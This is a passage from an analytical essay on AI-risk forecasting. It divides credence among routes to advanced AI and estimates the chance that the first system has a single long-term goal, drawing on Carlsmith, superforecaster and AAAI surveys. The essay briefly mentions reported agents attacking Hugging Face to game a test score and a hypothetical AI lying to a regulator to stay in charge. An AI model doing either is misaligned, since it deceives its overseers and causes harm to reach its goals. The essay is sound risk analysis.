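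Reasoning like this can justify worrying about almost anything if the imagined harm is large enough, so the probability has to cover every premise. If we combine the 63% chance that at least one capable optimiser appears with an assumed 10% chance that its improvements last long enough and an assumed 10% chance that nobody keeps pace with it, the chance of a runaway optimiser is 0.63 × 0.1 × 0.1, or about 0.6%. If there are in effect only 10 independent systems, it is about 0.01%. This calculation also assumes that the premises are unrelated, which they probably aren't. For example, strong returns to self-improvement would make it harder for rivals to catch up, which would raise the combined probability.

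An average over typical models reveals very little about a rare kind. If 0.1% of independent systems were capable optimisers, researchers would have to test about 3,000 systems to have a 95% chance of finding one, even with a test that never failed. There are far fewer independently trained leading models than that, so the fact that present ones seem harmless can't rule out the rare kind. Researchers learn more by studying what could produce it, such as which forms of training create lasting goals and whether an AI can pass its goals to its successor.

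A route can deserve attention because of where people use it, even if most systems that follow it are safe. An agent that writes marketing emails and an agent that designs the next model's training may have the same architecture and the same small chance of having a harmful long-term goal, but the second has far more opportunity to gain capability in pursuit of that goal. A company could reduce this opportunity by having people check any change an AI makes to its successor's training and by limiting the computing power its research agents can use without approval. It could take these steps without knowing which view of the route is correct.

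## How credence can be divided among the routes

Which safety research to fund depends partly on how probable each route to advanced AI is. Work on the characters that language models play, for example, may be useless for a planner that learns everything by trial and error. A company can, however, check what its research agents do to their successors' training without knowing which route is most likely.

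Credences in the five views need not add up to 100%, because more than one view can be true of the same system. A language-model agent could be a predictor playing a character and also have many context-dependent drives. If it turned out to rank all outcomes on one scale, the expected-utility view would be true of it too.

Some systems fit two routes even when everyone agrees about how they work. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) imagines an automated chief executive with four parts. One predicts how a plan would affect the company's long-term earnings, and another generates plans that the predictor rates highly. A third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth breaks the plan into tasks for further systems. No single part is trying to maximise earnings within the law, but the whole system is, so it counts both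 as a collection of services and as a planner with one objective.

One route can also turn into another. A reader of *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* thought that language models with more reinforcement learning, and perhaps a change to their memory, could probably make centuries of progress in Byrnes's sealed box. But the reader expected developers to reach that point by accidentally making the models ruthless. On that view, a system that started out imitating people would end up much like Byrnes's planner.

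### A partition that can be used

To divide probability, a forecaster needs one event and a set of routes that don't overlap and leave nothing out. Let the event be the arrival of the first advanced AI. Three questions, asked in this order, then assign that system to a route:

1. Does it depend on many specialised parts, none of which could do most of the work alone? If so, it counts as services.
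2. If not, did its developers pretrain it on human text and then train it by reinforcement? If so, it's a language-model agent.
3. If not, does it mainly learn from reward or plan with a learned model of the world? If so, it's a new planner.

Anything else counts as "other". The order settles most awkward cases. Carlsmith's chief executive counts as services, and a language model that developers have modified to keep learning by itself is still a language-model agent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a forecasting system that combines predictions from several models and uses another language model to analyse their reasoning. If any of these models could do most of the job alone, the combination is a language-model agent too.

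The expected-utility view gets no share of the credence because it describes how a system behaves, not how people build it. Instead, the forecaster can use it to ask further questions about every route, such as how likely the system is to have a single long-term goal. Predictors and bundles of drives are in the same row because both describe what might be inside a language-model agent. People who favour different descriptions can agree on that row's share but disagree about how likely a single goal is.

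"Other" covers a pure imitator with no reinforcement learning, and also designs that nobody has described. Its share should be above zero, even though we can't picture those designs, because the field has surprised its own members before. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, or AAAI (2025), said in a report on the future of AI research that even five years earlier, most researchers would have laughed at the idea of guiding leading AI systems with sentences in English. The share should probably be larger if advanced AI is further away, since an unknown design needs time to go from an idea to a working system.

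### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, and only the arithmetic is meant seriously. Let G be the claim that the first advanced AI has a single long-term goal. Its probability is

P(G) = Σ P(route) × P(G | route), summed over the four routes

| Route | Share | Chance of a single long-term goal | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model agents trained by reinforcement | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.110 |
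| New planners | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.150 |
| Services | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.0075 |
| Other | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.015 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.2825 |

The total probability that the first system has a single long-term goal is about 28%. Planners account for over half of that, 15 percentage points, although they have only a 25% chance of coming first. So a forecaster can think that language-model agents will probably come first and also that a first system with a single long-term goal would most likely be a planner.

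The total is most sensitive to the chance for language-model agents, because their share is the largest. If varied reinforcement learning is better at producing lasting goals than the forecaster thought, and the chance is 0.4 instead of 0.2, the product of their share and chance doubles to 0.22 and the total rises to about 39%. Doubling the chance for services would add less than one percentage point. An experiment on whether a language model's preferences carry over between kinds of work would therefore be more useful to this forecaster than a careful study of services.

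A single probability can also cover two quite different kinds of system. Suppose 0.45 of the 0.55 goes to language models that work under close supervision and have a 10% chance of having a single long-term goal. The other 0.10 goes to models that developers have modified to learn for long periods without people, and these have a 65% chance. The products are 0.045 and 0.065, which again add up to 0.11, but more than half of the concern about language-model agents now comes from less than a fifth of the credence assigned to them.

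Moving probability from one route to another changes the total only if the routes have different chances of ruthlessness. Byrnes, for example, expects ruthlessness from new planners and modified language models alike. A forecaster who applied his view to the first advanced AI might put the chance at 0.9 for both rows. The total would then be about 74%, however the forecaster divided the 0.80 between them.

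### Dates and different questions

How much credence each route deserves depends on when advanced AI arrives. If it arrives within five years, new planners would have little time to catch up, so language-model agents would have most of the probability. If it arrives later, language-model agents will have had many chances to reach it and failed, which makes planners much more likely.

The shares also depend on whether the question is about the first system or the most capable one. Suppose that ten years after the first system arrives, there's a 40% chance that planners have overtaken language-model agents or services if one of those came first, and a 20% chance that they have overtaken an "other" system. Suppose also that planners stay ahead if they came first, and that no other route overtakes anything. The invented shares would then be:

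| Route | First, within five years | First, later | First, overall | Most capable after ten more years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model agents | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| New planners | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| Services | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Other | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Chance of a single long-term goal | 22% | 35% | 28% | 41% |

The last row uses the same probability for each route as before. A forecaster with fixed opinions about every kind of system gives an answer of 22% or 41% depending on the question, so two people who cite these different figures might not disagree.

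A division by influence would look different again, and a forecaster interested in the economy could reasonably give services more than half.

### How one observation shifts the division

Suppose the forecaster starts with the overall shares for the first system and asks what would change them. One candidate is that, within a year, a company shows an agent that learned without human text and can do a week of a programmer's work. The forecaster thinks this has a 30% chance of happening if new planners will be first, 10% if an "other" system will be, and 5% if language-model agents or services will be. Bayes's rule multiplies each share by the chance of the observation on that route, then divides by the total so that the new shares add up to 1:

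P(route | observation) = P(route) × P(observation | route) / P(observation)

The products are 0.0275 for language-model agents, 0.075 for planners, 0.0075 for services and 0.005 for other routes, which add up to 0.115. Dividing each by the total gives planners 65%, language-model agents 24%, services 7% and other routes 4%. The chance of a single long-term goal rises from 28% to about 46%, even though the forecaster has learned nothing new about any agent's goals.

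If the year passes without such an agent, the credence in planners falls only from 25% to about 20%. This is weak evidence because a year without one was likely on every route. If language-model agents also still fall short that year, that counts in favor of planners and partly offsets the drop.

Dramatic news can be weak evidence too. LeCun's and Silver's companies have each raised over a billion dollars for their alternatives to today's language models. But investors would probably fund such attempts even if the attempts were going to fail. If the chance of this funding was 90% in worlds where planners come first and 70% in other worlds, the news should raise the credence in planners from 25% to 30%, however many articles report it.

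Other observations are evidence about the goals of AI systems but not about which route is most likely. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in pursuit of a test score. The attack helps more in estimating the goals of such agents. It is little evidence about whether a planner would overtake language models, because the agents were already language models.

It's also a mistake to treat the leading route as certain after calculating the probabilities. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen makes this point about an AI's motives, saying people should predict them by sampling from the final probabilities, not by choosing the motive whose probability the evidence raised most. A route that rose from 1% to 10% had the largest proportional gain in these examples, but it would still probably not happen.

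### Published probabilities on agentic systems

Nobody surveyed so far has answered exactly the questions in the worked example, so published figures have to be adapted to them. Carlsmith's are the most detailed. He asked about systems that outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as research or persuasion; that make and carry out plans using a model of the world; and that understand reasonably well what gaining or losing power would lead to. In 2021 he gave 80% to his second premise, that by 2070 there will be strong incentives to build and deploy such systems, given that doing so is possible and affordable. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, gave the same premise 90% in May 2023.

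These figures are high partly because the premise is broad. Carlsmith uses "incentives" to cover more than demand for agents. If people want tables and flammable wood is the cheapest material, he says there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if nobody wants a table that burns. Likewise, his premise holds if agentic planning is just the cheapest method available, or is hard to keep out of a sophisticated system. His idea of a planner is also broad, since a planner's goals needn't be simple, long-term or the same in every situation.

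A forecaster could therefore accept the 90% without changing any number in the worked example, because nearly all the language-model agents and planners would count toward it, as would collections of services like the automated chief executive. The figure rules out only a future of simple tools, and it gives almost no information about whether planners will have a single long-term goal.

One reason Carlsmith gave in 2021 for doubting that advanced AI would be agentic was that the AI systems of the time mostly didn't plan or didn't understand their situation. He thought this might indicate which systems would matter economically. Since then, developers have turned language models into agents and sold them widely, so his premise is largely out of date and the same reasoning now favours agentic systems.

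Small changes in a question's wording produce large differences in forecasts. The superforecasters gave an 80% chance that systems with Carlsmith's three properties would become possible and affordable by 2070, compared with his own 65%. In the same project they gave only a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070. The two answers can be consistent, because a system could outperform everyone at persuasion and military strategy without being general. But quoting only one would mislead readers about what the group expected.

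### What AI researchers said about current methods

A panel of 24 experienced researchers produced AAAI's March 2025 report, as Smith (2025) describes in *Report on the future of AI research*. The panel also asked the wider AI research community a question closer to the division between routes, and 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield artificial general intelligence.

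Of the 475 people sampled, 67% gave a university as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research, and about 20% were students. They could choose which topics to answer questions about. For example, just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other AI with a body. The 76% is therefore best read as the opinion of the respondents who chose to answer the questions on general intelligence.

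The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* describes this result too narrowly in its headline, since the question covered all current approaches, not just language models. The answers also don't directly give a probability of success. Suppose the 76% who chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely" meant a 20% chance of success on average, and everyone else meant 65%. The average would be 0.76 × 0.20 + 0.24 × 0.65, or about 31%, which is far from confidence that current methods will fail.

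A low answer also does not imply a low share for language-model agents. If the first advanced AI were a language model with a new kind of long-term memory, a respondent could say that scaling alone had failed, but the partition's rules would still assign the result to the language-model route. The 0.55 in the worked example is therefore compatible with considerable scepticism about scaling.

The phrase "current AI approaches" is also dated, because researchers answered before most of the growth in reinforcement learning during 2025. A respondent who thought mainly of pretraining larger networks was judging a method that developers have since changed. The answers are still evidence that many researchers expected something to be missing, but they can't show whether the newer training supplies it.

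AAAI's respondents were more specific about what might be missing for reasoning. 61.8% said that symbolic techniques, which manipulate explicit statements and rules, would have to make up at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning. Yet only 44.7% agreed that reasoning involves a search process. By October 2026, the website AIhub described language models as disrupting all parts of mathematics. This makes a minimum of one half look high but doesn't refute it, because some AI mathematics relies on proof checkers, which are symbolic programs.

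In AAAI's survey, 75% of the respondents who answered the questions on embodied AI thought embodiment was important for the future of AI research, though AAAI warns that these people had chosen the topic. If they're right, a planner that learns by acting in the physical world deserves a larger share of credence. But embodiment can be important for research without being necessary for the first advanced AI, which by this report's definition only has to do intellectual work.

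### Forecasts of what the AI will want

Other forecasts take the language-model route for granted and ask about the agent's goals. AI 2027, a 2025 scenario about rapid AI progress, features a fictional model called Agent-3. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* sets out several hypotheses about what it would want:

- the goals that its developers wrote down, for example in training guidelines or direct instructions;
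- the goals that they intended, which might differ from what they wrote;
- an unintended version of either, so that the model is aligned in some ways but not others;
- reward, or a high score on whatever training measures;
- things that went along with reward in training, or means that help with most goals, such as resources.

These hypotheses describe the content of a goal, so a forecaster can't count credence in them as credence in AIs with single long-term goals. In the discussion of *What goals will AIs have?*, which covers the same hypotheses, the writer said that whether an AI acts on consequences or on something like virtues is mostly separate from which hypothesis is true. An AI whose developers wanted it to be honest might simply refuse to lie, or it might try to maximise the total amount of honesty in the world and lie to a regulator to stay in charge of increasing it. Both AIs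 could be described as valuing honesty, but only the second would have a goal with no limit. The hypotheses about reward and its correlates mostly assume an AI that acts on consequences, though a trained system might also acquire virtues that were merely correlated with reward.

A detailed story can make a forecast of an AI's exact goal seem much more certain than its writers think it is. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026, Lifland tried to remember the probability the scenario's team had given to the particular outcome in their story, and thought it was "maybe 10% or 20%". He explained that an AI's exact goal is so hard to predict that any one answer will be unlikely.

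### Weighing disagreement

Averaging experts' opinions is reasonable when they're answering the same question, but the result depends on whether one averages their overall chances or the numbers behind them. Suppose Maria and Tom consider only language-model agents and planners. Maria gives language-model agents a 90% share and a 10% chance of having a single long-term goal, and planners a 10% share and a 20% chance. Her overall chance of such a goal is 11%. Tom gives language-model agents a 20% share and a 30% chance, and planners an 80% share and a 90% chance, so his overall chance is 78%. The average of their overall chances is about 45%. Averaging their shares and chances before multiplying gives about 36%, because it loses the connection between Tom's belief that planners are likely and his belief that they would probably have a single long-term goal.

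Something similar may have happened with the superforecasters. Their probabilities for Carlsmith's six premises were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%, which multiply to about 0.2%, but they put the probability that all six were true at 1%. Carlsmith's own probabilities were 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 5%. He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

The superforecasters were more confident than Carlsmith that people would be able to build agentic systems and would have strong reasons to. They disagreed with him mainly about what would follow. They gave a 5% chance that serious failures would lead to the permanent disempowerment of humanity, while he gave 40%. A better division of credence among the routes would therefore have done little to reduce their disagreement.

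The way a forecaster breaks up a question can bias the answer. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* complains that Carlsmith's steps all lead towards catastrophe, which may produce lower estimates than asking what it would take to reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Dividing credence among routes can introduce a similar bias. Someone who lists six kinds of planner and one kind of language-model agent will probably give planners too much credence, because each item on the list seems to deserve a little. Forecasters can check for this by merging the planners into one row, estimating again, and seeing whether their total credence changes.

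Forecasters' track records help less than one would hope. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that in early 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy, by 2028. The median expert expected this by 2030, and the median member of the public by 2033. By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several AI systems had probably matched the superforecasters' score. If it's right, the superforecasters' median forecast was the closest, but all three were probably too late.

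Good Judgment, a company that organises superforecasters, disputes the result in its essay *Not So Fast*. The essay argues that the human score dates from July 2024 and came from individuals who worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams and revise often. Matching that score therefore isn't the same as beating a current team. The result is still evidence against forecasts that put such milestones well into the 2030s, though a good record on questions that resolve within months is weak evidence about which paradigm will lead in 2045.

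The people who know a route best tend to be the ones who chose to work on it. LeCun, Silver and Sutton have companies that depend on alternatives to today's language models, and the companies that sell language models have the opposite interest. The technical arguments from both groups deserve consideration, but agreement among colleagues working on the same route shouldn't count as many independent opinions.

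*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together people concerned about AI risk and people sceptical of it. The questions that would most change the concerned group's minds were about alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. Progress in many AI capabilities wasn't a strong crux for either group, so another benchmark record probably wouldn't change either group's views. The Hugging Face attack is closer to what the sceptics had in mind, although agents pursuing a test score aren't clearly seeking power.

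### Why attention need not follow probability

A forecaster who gives language-model agents a 55% chance of being the route to advanced AI has no reason to give them 55% of the research money. The split should also depend on how much harm each kind of system could do, since a rare kind could do more than the typical one, and on how much work others are already doing on each.

Suppose 900 researchers study the safety of language-model agents, 30 study the safety of new planners, and each doubling of the number of people on a route brings the same amount of progress. The value of one more researcher is then proportional to the route's importance divided by the number already working on it. If importance is each route's contribution to the chance of a single long-term goal, the next researcher is worth 0.110/900 on language-model agents and 0.150/30 on planners, or about 41 times as much on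 planners. Nobody knows exactly what the planners will look like, so perhaps nine tenths of the early work on them will be wasted. Even then, the next researcher would do about four times as much good working on planners.

Timing can be a reason to work on language-model agents now, even for someone who thinks planners are more dangerous in the end. If language-model agents arrive first, their problems need solutions sooner, and safe agents could later help people study planners. This reason is weaker if research on planners takes a long time and can't easily be sped up.

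Small efforts to detect a change of route are also worth more than the current shares suggest. If planners have a 25% chance of being the route to advanced AI and almost nobody is testing them, a small team that tries each new planner on ordinary office work could give everyone else an early reason to switch to planners.
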